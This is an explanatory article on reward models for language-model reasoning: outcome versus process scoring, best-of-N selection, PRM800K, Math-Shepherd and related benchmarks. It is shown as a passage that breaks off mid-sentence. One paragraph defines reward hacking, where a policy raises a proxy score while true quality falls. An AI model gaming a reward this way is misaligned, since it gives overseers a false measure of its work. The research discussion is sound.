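# Reward models in reasoning: choosing answers, expanding solution paths and training models

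## What a reward model is and what it is used for

A reward model is a learned model that scores the output of another model. In reasoning tasks the output is a worked solution, such as a calculation, a proof or a computer program, and the score estimates how good the solution is. The model that writes the solutions is called the policy model. Both are usually large language models, which generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers use the scores to choose among several solutions when answering a question, to filter machine-written solutions before training on them, and as the reward in reinforcement learning.

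Reward models for language models came from work on human preferences, where people compare two chatbot replies and a model learns to predict which one they prefer. The task is different in reasoning, because a solution can be right or wrong regardless of what people prefer, and the error can be at a particular line. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained an early reward model for reasoning. It took a grade-school math problem and a candidate solution and returned the probability that the solution was correct. They called it a verifier, a term still used as a synonym for reward model.

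### Why an answer key is not enough

Given a problem $p$, the policy model writes a series of steps $\tau = (\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_n)$, the last of which ends with the final answer. How the text is divided into steps is a matter of convention. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats every line as a step. Later researchers have put the boundaries where the policy model's confidence drops, or have asked another language model to divide the text.

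A rule-based checker can often grade the result without a learned model. It is a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs code against a set of tests. It takes little compute and is easy to understand, and Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, judge it less open to exploitation than a learned score. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, learned from rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct formatting.

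But the checker needs an answer key or a set of tests. A person with a new question has no key, so they cannot use a checker to choose among ten candidate answers, even in school arithmetic. In many other fields, a key is expensive to obtain or does not exist.

A final-answer checker also ignores the steps before the answer. Uesato and colleagues measured how often those steps contain errors when the answer is right. They asked people to mark each step in correctly answered solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems published by Cobbe and colleagues. One of their models had learned only from whether its final answers were right, apart from five worked examples in its prompt. Another had learned to imitate solutions written by people. The two got the final answer wrong about equally often, on 23.5% and 22.3% of problems. But among solutions with right answers, 19.8% of the first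 model's contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. The markers disagreed a good deal, and the 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both must object to a step and rises to 31.7% if one objection is enough. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but a solution with a right answer can clearly contain bad reasoning.

### Scoring whole solutions and scoring steps

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution. In the notation of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, this is

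$$r = R(p, \tau).$$

A process reward model (PRM) gives a score to each step, computed from the problem and the text up to and including that step:

$$r_i = R(p, \tau_1, \ldots, \tau_i).$$

Since $r_i$ depends on nothing after step $i$, a PRM can grade a solution that the policy model has not finished writing.

The distinction between the two is less clear in practice than the formulas suggest. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier only on final-answer labels, but it produced a prediction after every token. Uesato and colleagues found that the predictions of their outcome-trained reward models agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the outcome labels used in training. They warned that this might be peculiar to their dataset.

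Both kinds can learn from examples labelled correct ($y = 1$) or incorrect ($y = 0$). The usual training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then the cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\big[\, y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r) \,\big],$$

averaged over the examples, with $r$ between 0 and 1. In words, the model pays for every bit of probability it puts on the wrong verdict, and it pays steeply for confident mistakes. A score of 0.9 for a correct solution costs 0.11 (in natural logarithms), while the same 0.9 for an incorrect one costs 2.30. For a PRM the loss adds up this expression over the steps, each with its own label, which comes either from a human annotator or from an automatic procedure.

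Sometimes the data hold only comparisons, in which one solution $\tau^+$ is better than another, $\tau^-$. The standard choice here is the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(R(p,\tau^+) - R(p,\tau^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the better solution wins, and training widens that gap. The loss is 0.13 when the better solution scores 2 points higher, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the better solution scores 2 points lower. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the difference between scores.

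A score of 3 from a reward model trained on pairs means nothing by itself. Both solutions in a training pair answer the same problem, so the scores can rank solutions to one problem, but nothing in the loss makes a 3 on an easy problem comparable with a 3 on a hard one. A developer who wants to keep every solution that scores above a fixed threshold, across thousands of problems, is better off with a model trained by cross-entropy, which is trained to estimate a probability.

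### A bare number or a written critique

A discriminative reward model outputs only a number. Developers typically build one by taking a language model, removing the part that predicts the next token, and putting in its place a small layer that produces a score. A generative reward model keeps the ability to write. It first produces an analysis of the solution or the step, and the score comes from that text. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe a common way of reading it off: after the critique, look at the raw scores $q_{\text{yes}}$ and $q_{\text{no}}$ that the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no" as its verdict, and compute

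$$r = \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}} + e^{q_{\text{no}}}}.$$

Either design can score whole solutions or single steps.

A person can inspect the critique a generative reward model writes, and the critique also seems to improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues collected comparisons in which the generative and discriminative models started from the same base model. In one, which used 500 competition mathematics problems, choosing the best of 32 solutions gave about 80% correct answers with a discriminative model and about 87% with a generative one. These comparisons fix the number of sampled solutions but don't count the computation used to write the critiques. A generative model may write as much text to judge a solution as the policy model wrote to produce it. Liu and colleagues also cite a finding by Singhi and colleagues that using the same computation to sample more solutions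 can be more effective.

### An example with a slip in step three

Suppose the policy model is given this problem: A bakery bakes 6 trays of 15 rolls, sells 40 rolls loose and packs the rest in bags of 5, which it sells for 3 dollars each. How much do the bags bring in? The answer is 30 dollars, and the model writes the four steps below. The values in the last column are invented for illustration.

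| Step | Text of the step | Correctness label | Value label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 15 = 90 rolls in all | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 90 − 40 = 50 rolls left to pack | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 50 ÷ 5 = 12 bags | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 12 × 3 = 36 dollars | 0 (disputed) | 0 |

The outcome label for this solution is a single 0, because 36 is wrong. A good ORM would return a low score, perhaps 0.1, which would not show where the error is.

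Correctness labels record whether each step is logically right, which shows where the error occurs. The fourth step is hard to label because its arithmetic is right (twelve times three is 36), but it carries the earlier error forward. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake and counted everything from there on as incorrect, which gives the 0 in the table. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, stopped at the first incorrect step and gave the PRM no label for anything after it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids the question by labeling the whole text so far, which either contains an error or does not. Under all of these conventions, the PRM's real task is to find the first error.

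Value labels measure something else, namely the chance that the solution will end correctly if the policy model carries on from this point. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines it as a conditional probability, here

$$q_i = \Pr(\text{final answer correct} \mid p, \tau_1, \ldots, \tau_i).$$

One can estimate the value by sampling rollouts (continuations written by the policy model) and calculating the fraction that reach the right answer. In the table, 8 of 10 rollouts succeed after step one and 9 of 10 after step two, where less work remains. After the mistake, 2 of 10 still succeed because the policy model corrects it in those two. After step four, the value is 0 because the wrong answer has already been given.

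Correctness depends on what the policy model has already written, while value depends on what happens when it continues, so the two can differ. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how an incorrect step can have a high value because the policy model later corrects itself, and how a correct step can have a low value because the policy model later makes a mistake. Value also depends on which policy model continues the solution. A stronger one raises the value of the same half-finished solution without changing its correctness.

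Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that the literature uses "process reward model" both for models that predict a step's correctness and for models that predict its value. They use correctness in their own work. Some definitions mix the two. For example, Uesato and colleagues count a step as a "major mistake" if it states something false or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the answer. Pan and colleagues describe a reward model, DuaShepherd, that predicts correctness and value separately and does better than a model that predicts only value.

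If the last line instead read "12 × 3 = 30 dollars", a second error would cancel the first. A rule-based checker would accept the solution, and the outcome label and the value after step four would both change to 1. The correctness label of step three would still be 0. An ORM trained on answer checking would learn from this solution as an example of good work.

To compare whole solutions with a PRM, its step scores must be combined into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct. If a PRM scored the original four steps 0.98, 0.97, 0.05 and 0.30, the product would be about 0.014. Others take the lowest score, here 0.05, or the last, here 0.30. Using only the last score would make this solution look much better than it is.

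### Three uses

Test-time scaling means spending extra computation to get a better answer from the policy model without changing its weights. The simplest method is best-of-N, which samples N solutions to a problem, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues did this with 100 solutions per problem. Majority voting instead returns the most common final answer and needs no reward model. It fails whenever the most common answer is wrong, whereas a good reward model can pick out a correct solution that appears only once in a hundred samples. Best-of-N still fails if none of the samples is correct. A PRM also allows solution-path expansion, in which the policy model branches a partial solution into several continuations and the PRM's scores are used to choose which ones to extend.

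Reward models also help to make training data. Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on worked examples, adjusting its weights to make the text of each example more probable. People once wrote most of these examples, but now a policy model often writes its own, a reward model decides which ones to keep, and the improved policy model writes the next batch. A PRM can reject a solution that reached the right answer through a wrong step, which an answer key would accept. Scoring mistakes have a longer-lasting effect here than at test time, because training on a bad solution changes the model's weights. A high-scoring solution is also not always a useful example. Liu and colleagues report a result in which small models learned less from solutions polished by a stronger model than from solutions closer to their own style, even though the polished ones scored higher.

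In reinforcement learning the policy model tries out solutions, receives a reward for each, and shifts its weights so that well-rewarded solutions become more likely. Formally, training looks for the policy model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[R(p,\tau)\big] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

the average reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this training. An ORM pays out once, at the end. A PRM pays along the way, which should make it easier to tell which steps earned the reward. Whether it does so in practice is a matter of dispute: Liu and colleagues find that PRMs often beat ORMs at picking solutions, and that the advantage is much less clear in reinforcement learning. The border with data-making is also thin. What Uesato and colleagues call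 reinforcement learning with an ORM consisted of sampling 96 solutions per problem, keeping the one with the highest score, and fine-tuning on it.

All three uses push towards high scores, but a score is only a stand-in for quality. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward (the score being maximised) rises while the true reward (the quality the score is supposed to measure) stays the same or falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition and proved that, if the learner can adopt any policy, no proxy can rule out such a fall unless the proxy or the true reward is constant.

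## "Let's Verify Step by Step": picking one of many finished solutions

Best-of-N relies on repeated sampling. If the policy model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts is correct is

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Coverage grows fast with the number of attempts. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has an 84% chance of solving it at least once in 1,860 attempts, the number Lightman and colleagues used. Accuracy then depends on whether the selector picks a correct solution.

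The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using an average $p$ across problems overestimates coverage. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, to MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions in 14 subjects. A single attempt was right 50.3% of the time. If every question had a $p$ of 0.5, 16 attempts would include a correct answer to nearly all of them. The measured figure was 85.9%, because some questions have a $p$ close to zero. Majority voting over the same 16 attempts scored 57.5%, so a better selector could gain up to about 28 points. Part of that gap is luck, however, because 16 random guesses at a ten-option question include the right letter 81% of the time.

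Two earlier experiments on grade-school arithmetic had shown that a learned selector could close part of this gap. Cobbe and colleagues found that using their verifier to pick from 100 samples helped about as much as making the policy model 30 times larger, though accuracy began to fall beyond about 400 samples. They trained the policy model for only two passes over its data. Further passes continued to improve its accuracy on single attempts but made its samples too similar, which lowered coverage.

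Uesato and colleagues then compared outcome and process scoring directly and found almost no difference. With 96 samples per problem, majority voting got 22.3% of final answers wrong, compared with 14.8% for an ORM and 14.1% for a PRM. Both reward models scored solutions for weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and returns the answer with the highest total. The PRM started from the weights of the finished ORM and was trained on only 1,560 solutions marked by people, so the near tie gave little evidence of how well a PRM would do with many more step labels.

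### Collecting 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more labels and used harder problems. The problems came from MATH, a dataset of 12,500 competition questions whose answers a program can check. The policy model was GPT-4 before any reinforcement learning. They trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, then taught it to put each step on a new line by training it on some of its own correct solutions.

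Annotators read these solutions and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct and makes progress, while a neutral step is acceptable but adds little, or is technically valid but slightly misleading. The annotators could see the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to steer them towards one way of solving the problem. To qualify, each annotator had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

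Annotators' time was the main constraint, so the choice of solutions mattered. The PRM learns little from a solution with an obvious mistake. In each of ten rounds, the researchers sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with their current best PRM, and sent annotators the highest-scoring ones that had reached a wrong answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. Before each new round, they retrained the PRM on all the labels collected so far.

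As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end correctly, but 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, because failed solutions usually get several steps right before going wrong.

MATH's standard test set has 5,000 problems. Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of these into the training set and kept a random 500 for testing. Those 500 later became a standard benchmark, MATH-500.

### Process scores against outcome scores

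For each of the 500 problems, the policy model wrote 1,860 solutions. The PRM's top choice was correct on 78.2% of problems and the ORM's on 72.4%, a difference of 29 problems. Majority voting scored slightly below the ORM. The PRM led at every number of samples, and its lead grew with more samples. It also led at every level of difficulty, including the easiest fifth of problems, where the ORM became slightly worse with more samples. Weighted voting, which had improved Uesato and colleagues' results by about a point, made no noticeable difference.

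These two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set had 100 ordinary samples per problem and was about ten times larger than the PRM's, which consisted mostly of convincing but wrong solutions. The 5.8-point difference could therefore come from the kind of label or from the choice of solutions.

Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the two. They used much smaller models, and their large PRM took the place of the annotators. Three series of reward models learned from identical solutions and differed only in their labels:

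- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first error;
- one label per solution from the large PRM, "correct" only if it accepted every step;
- one label per solution from checking the final answer.

Training on step labels gave the best selector at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second, clearly ahead of answer checking, which marks solutions as correct even when they reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Step labels did better than whole-solution labels from the same PRM because they show where the first error is. Both kinds of label indicate that every step of a correct solution is right, but when a solution is incorrect, the ORM has to infer which of perhaps fifteen lines went wrong. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for process scoring, although it rests on one dataset and on a model's labels.

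Using the same set-up, the researchers estimated that labelling convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random.

MATH problems circulate online, and GPT-4 may have seen some of them. Lightman and colleagues therefore also tested the selectors on questions from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American students take in high school, and the AMC mathematics competitions, all published after GPT-4's training data ended. Each selector chose from 100 samples.

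| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every test, even in chemistry and physics, for which it had no labels. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, and its small overall lead over voting comes entirely from the competition questions. The exams are short, so a four-point gap on AP Physics is two questions.

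The PRM still made mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The problem asks for the probability that both bags end up with their original contents. The policy model counted five favourable outcomes, one per colour, but there are ten, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour Alice gave him when he draws. The PRM accepted both this step and the wrong final answer of 1/6. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that newer PRMs, both discriminative and generative, also tend to give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. It attributes this partly to training data, such as PRM800K, in which correct steps outnumber incorrect ones.

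### Turning step scores into a choice

The three selectors can disagree on the bakery problem from earlier (6 trays of 15 rolls, 40 sold loose, the rest in bags of 5 at 3 dollars a bag), where the answer is 30 dollars. Suppose the policy model writes four solutions, with these invented scores:

| Solution | Steps | Answer | ORM score | PRM step scores | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 15 = 90; 90 − 40 = 50; 50 × 3 = 150 | 150 | 0.45 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.08 | 0.08 |
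| B | 6 × 15 = 90; 90 × 3 = 270; 40 × 3 = 120; 270 − 120 = 150 | 150 | 0.40 | 0.98, 0.12, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.004 |
| C | 6 × 15 = 80; 80 − 40 = 40; 40 ÷ 5 = 8; 8 × 3 = 24 | 24 | 0.81 | 0.25, 0.93, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.21 |
| D | 6 × 15 = 90; 90 ÷ 5 = 18; 40 ÷ 5 = 8; 18 − 8 = 10; 10 × 3 = 30 | 30 | 0.64 | 0.97, 0.90, 0.86, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.65 |

Majority voting returns 150 dollars, because two solutions don't account for the price being per bag. The ORM picks C, which looks like a typical correct solution but has one mistake in its first line. The PRM picks D, which uses an unusual method but has no mistakes. Weighting the votes by the ORM's scores would give 150 dollars a total of 0.85, just ahead of C, so it would return the same wrong answer as majority voting.

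The PRM's choice also depends on how its step scores are combined into one number. D has the higher product and the higher minimum, but C has the higher last score, 0.96 to 0.94. A PRM trained as Lightman and colleagues trained theirs could well produce scores like C's, because its training included no labels for steps after the first error, so its scores for those steps are unreliable.

The product also has a drawback, since it penalises long solutions. Ten steps that each score 0.97 multiply to 0.74, while thirty such steps multiply to 0.40. The minimum is 0.97 in both cases. Lightman and colleagues found little difference in practice, with 78.2% for the product and 77.6% for the minimum. Lee and colleagues also found small differences when they picked from 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B. They got 64.9% with either the minimum or the product, 64.2% with the last score and 63.6% with the mean.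 The mean did worst for four of their five policy models, presumably because one bad step barely lowers the average of many good ones.

### Beyond mathematics

Lightman and colleagues wrote that they did not know how broadly their result would apply outside mathematics. Lee and colleagues tested this by building four reward models from the same base model: a discriminative ORM and PRM, and a generative ORM and PRM.

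They began with mathematics, training reward models on PRM800K and using them to choose among 16 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general model. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as it had in 2023. They then trained new reward models on MMLU-Pro, starting from a 14-billion-parameter model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B), and used them to choose among 16 answers from each of five policy models. The PRM column scores each answer by its lowest step score.

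| Policy model | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% | 90.2% |

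The discriminative PRM no longer has an advantage over the discriminative ORM. Their scores are always within a point of each other, and the generative ORM is the most accurate throughout. The generative ORM is also much slower, taking about 0.057 seconds per answer, compared with 0.0005 for either discriminative model.

One likely cause is noise in the step labels. People labelled the steps in PRM800K, but another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, labelled those for MMLU-Pro. Outcome labels avoid this problem because they come straight from the answer key. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the PRM800K labels at random, the discriminative PRM got much worse. However, replacing many of the MMLU-Pro labels with labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the PRM's score only from 65.6% to 66.6%. Either the new labels were not much better, or noise is only part of the cause.

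Lee and colleagues also blame length. A PRM has to get every step right to accept a good solution. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, a correct solution of 5 steps survives 77% of the time and one of 30 steps only 21%. Their formal version takes the logarithm of the product of the step scores, so that the errors at each step add up. Let $T$ be the number of steps and $\sigma^2$ the least average variance of the error per step. Suppose errors are uncorrelated when they lie more than $k$ steps apart, and that closer ones have a covariance of at least $-\rho$, which limits how far they can cancel. Then

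$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{error in the log score})^2\big] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T,$$

which grows with $T$ as long as $\sigma^2 > 2k\rho$. For ORMs they prove a limit that does not depend on length. But that proof takes as a premise that the variance of an ORM's error has a ceiling independent of length, which is most of what it sets out to show. An ORM reading a long solution could also become less reliable.

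The measurements partly support the argument. The PRMs' verdicts became worse than the ORMs' as solutions grew longer. Across the 14 subjects, though, the correlation between average length and the gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative PRM and only −0.06 for the discriminative one.

Solutions also sometimes recover from an error. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with human step labels, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step and still end with the right answer. PRMs did especially badly on these, since their training treats a solution as failed from its first error onward. Rejecting such a solution loses a good candidate for someone who only wants the right answer. But some of these solutions may reach the right answer only because two errors cancel, and someone who wants sound reasoning would be right to reject those. Best-of-N accuracy counts only final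 answers, so it doesn't distinguish solutions that recover from an error from those whose errors cancel.

Other evidence on transfer is mixed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, found that PRMs trained on mathematics chose programs about as well as PRMs trained for code. Transfer to the humanities looks harder. *ContextPRM* (2025) argues that existing PRMs learn what counts as correct in one field and struggle elsewhere. Its own PRM learns whether each step follows coherently from the ones before, which improved accuracy in non-mathematical subjects. A coherence score would presumably miss the error in an argument that follows smoothly from a false legal rule. Lee and colleagues found that the simplest remedy was broad training data. Their discriminative models did much worse when trained on one subject at a time instead of all 14.

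### Policy models that reason at length

Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write long exploratory text before they answer. In this text, the models try an approach, express doubt about it, check it on a small case and start again. PRM800K contains nothing like this, and PRMs trained on short, tidy solutions may score it incorrectly.

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested one widely used PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with seven policy models. Three were reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and gpt-oss-20b) and four were ordinary mathematical models. At each step the policy model wrote five continuations, and the PRM chose which one to keep. This task differs from picking a finished solution and may be harder, since Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that choosing step by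 step was one to two points worse than choosing at the end.

The ordinary models improved on all three benchmarks compared with a single unguided attempt. Mathstral-7B, for example, went from 40% to 54.6% on MATH-500. The reasoning models got worse in eight of nine cases, but most of the drops were small. Qwen3-8B fell from 74% to 72.8% on MATH-500, a difference of six problems out of 500, which could be chance. In the ninth case, the DeepSeek model rose from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench. The results support the claim that this PRM usually fails to help reasoning models, but they are weaker evidence that it harms them.

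Dontsov and colleagues then looked for an explanation inside the PRM using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into many features that each respond to some pattern in the text. They found 50 features consistently more active on text from reasoning models. Of these, 40 tracked formatting, such as white space, unusual characters and punctuation, and only 10 tracked mathematical content. They concluded that the PRM responds to style instead of substance.

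The evidence suggests this conclusion but doesn't establish it. The researchers selected those 50 features because they separate one kind of text from another, and the two kinds obviously differ in formatting. They did not switch the features off to see whether the scores changed. A second test gives the conclusion slight support. For reasoning models' output, a simple linear formula could predict much of the PRM's final score from activity in its second layer, before much processing. For ordinary models' output, these predictions were accurate only from the later layers. This is consistent with a PRM that judges unfamiliar text by its surface, but the study covers only one PRM.

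### Agreement between different models

Majority voting has a known weakness, which is that samples from one model tend to repeat the same mistakes. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, replaced the repeated samples with different models. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions per problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 then solved the problem once each, without seeing the candidates, and Qwen3-235B added one more vote. The method returns the candidate whose answer has the most votes. Liu compared this jury with four trained reward models, all choosing from the same 12 candidates:

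| Selector | MATH-500 (500 problems) | AIME 2024 (30) | GPQA (198) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6% | 50.0% | 32.3% |
| AceMath-72B-RM (an ORM) | 95.6% | 56.7% | 30.3% |
| ThinkPRM-14B (generative) | 93.6% | 33.3% | 26.8% |
| Jury | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| Perfect selector | 98.6% | 56.7% | 53.0% |

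AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. On MATH-500, the same problems on which the 2023 PRM clearly beat majority voting, all three PRMs now score below majority voting. One reason is that the policy model has become so good that voting already gets 95.2% right. A perfect selector would get 98.6%, which is only 17 more problems, while a PRM has many chances to lose problems by overruling a correct majority.

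The jury works because different models make different mistakes. Liu found that errors had a correlation of 0.68 between two samples from one model and 0.47 between models from different developers. When errors are less correlated, the wrong votes are spread over different answers while votes for the right answer add up. Voting cannot correct a misconception that all the models share. All four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong on 6 of the 198 GPQA questions, though two of those answers were correct and the grading program had failed to recognise them.

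The comparison gives the jury an advantage. A PRM reads the candidates once, while the jury uses several strong models that solve the problem afresh, which takes more computation and adds knowledge that the policy model may lack. When one member is much stronger than the others, the jury does no better than that member alone. The jury's lead over the best reward model on MATH-500 is five problems and could be chance.

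The scores outside mathematics also look too low. Liu ran the jury on MMLU-Pro as well, where even perfect selection among Qwen3-235B's 12 candidates would have been right only 48.9% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, with about a thirtieth of the parameters, scored 50.3% with single attempts in the test by Lee and colleagues. The two tests used different samples of questions, but that is unlikely to explain the result. The prompts or the grading probably lost many correct answers, so the mathematics results deserve more weight than the science ones.

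Majority voting also needs answers that a program can compare. Numbers and multiple-choice letters are easy to compare, and Liu extended the idea to code by checking whether two programs give the same outputs on the same inputs. Two proofs of the same theorem end in the same statement whether or not they are valid, so someone has to read the steps to distinguish a good proof from a bad one.

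## Math-Shepherd and the Qwen reward models: labelling steps without people

Human annotators made about 800,000 judgements for PRM800K, which covers only 12,000 problems. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with random sampling. Its method needs problems with known answers and a language model (the completer) that can finish a partial solution. This kind of sampling, called Monte Carlo estimation, became a common way to produce step labels, and much of the later work on PRMs deals with errors in those labels.

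### Labelling a step by finishing the solution

To label step $i$, cut the solution after that step. Give the completer the problem and steps 1 to $i$, let it write $K$ continuations, and compare each final answer $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$. The soft label is the share of continuations that end correctly:

$$\hat q_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*].$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation ends correctly and 0 if none does. The method then repeats this for the next step. Wang and colleagues used $K = 8$ continuations per step and a completer with 7 billion parameters to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. The method saves annotators' time but requires considerable computation, since a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations.

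The table shows step labels, with $K = 8$, for two solutions to the earlier bakery problem (6 trays of 15 rolls, 40 sold loose, the rest in bags of 5 at 3 dollars a bag, answer 30 dollars). One solution has a slip in its third step, and the other is correct but uses an unusual method. The counts are invented.

| Solution | Step | Correct continuations | Soft label | Hard label | Error so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
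| With a slip | 6 × 15 = 90 rolls | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | no |
| | 90 − 40 = 50 rolls to pack | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | no |
| | 50 ÷ 5 = 12 bags | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | yes |
| | 12 × 3 = 36 dollars | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Unusual method | 6 × 15 = 90 rolls | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | no |
| | 90 ÷ 5 = 18 bags if none were sold loose | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | no |
| | 40 ÷ 5 = 8 bags' worth sold loose | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | no |
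| | (18 − 8) × 3 = 30 dollars | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | no |

After the wrong division, two continuations recompute it, get 10 bags and finish correctly. The wrong step therefore gets a hard label of 1, and the first error appears to be in step four. In the other solution, all eight continuations from the 18 bags leave out the loose rolls, multiply 18 by 3 and answer 54. The step is sound but gets a 0, so a PRM trained on this label learns to reject a valid approach.

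Both labels are right as measures of step value but wrong as measures of step correctness. Both also depend on the completer. A stronger completer might finish correctly from the 18 bags six times out of eight, which would fix that label. It might also repair the wrong division every time, which would raise the wrong step's soft label to 1.

Sampling more continuations makes a wrong step more likely to get a hard label of 1. If the step has value $q$, the chance of this is $1-(1-q)^K$, the same formula as for coverage. With $q = 0.05$, it is 19% for $K = 4$, 34% for $K = 8$ and 96% for $K = 64$. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels agreed with theirs on 86% of steps at $K = 4$, and agreement fell as $K$ rose. Soft labels came closer to the human labels with more continuations, but at $K = 8$ the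 standard error for a step with value 0.5 is still 0.18.

Still, the labels worked well for choosing answers. The Math-Shepherd PRM, choosing from 256 LLaMA2-70B solutions per problem, picked a correct one on 44.5% of MATH-500, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. It also beat a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, so human labels seemed unnecessary. Wang and colleagues attributed this advantage to having four times as much data and to a difference in style between the PRM800K solutions, which GPT-4 wrote, and the test solutions, which smaller open models wrote.

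### ProcessBench: finding the first wrong step

Best-of-N accuracy tests a PRM indirectly, but *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether it can find errors. Given a problem and a solution, the PRM must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The 3,400 solutions come from 12 open-weight models and cover problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled the solutions, and a solution was kept only if three of at most five experts agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions, so the benchmark probably contains too few of the hardest cases to judge.

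The score, called F1, combines the accuracy $a_{\text{err}}$ on solutions with an error and the accuracy $a_{\text{ok}}$ on solutions without one:

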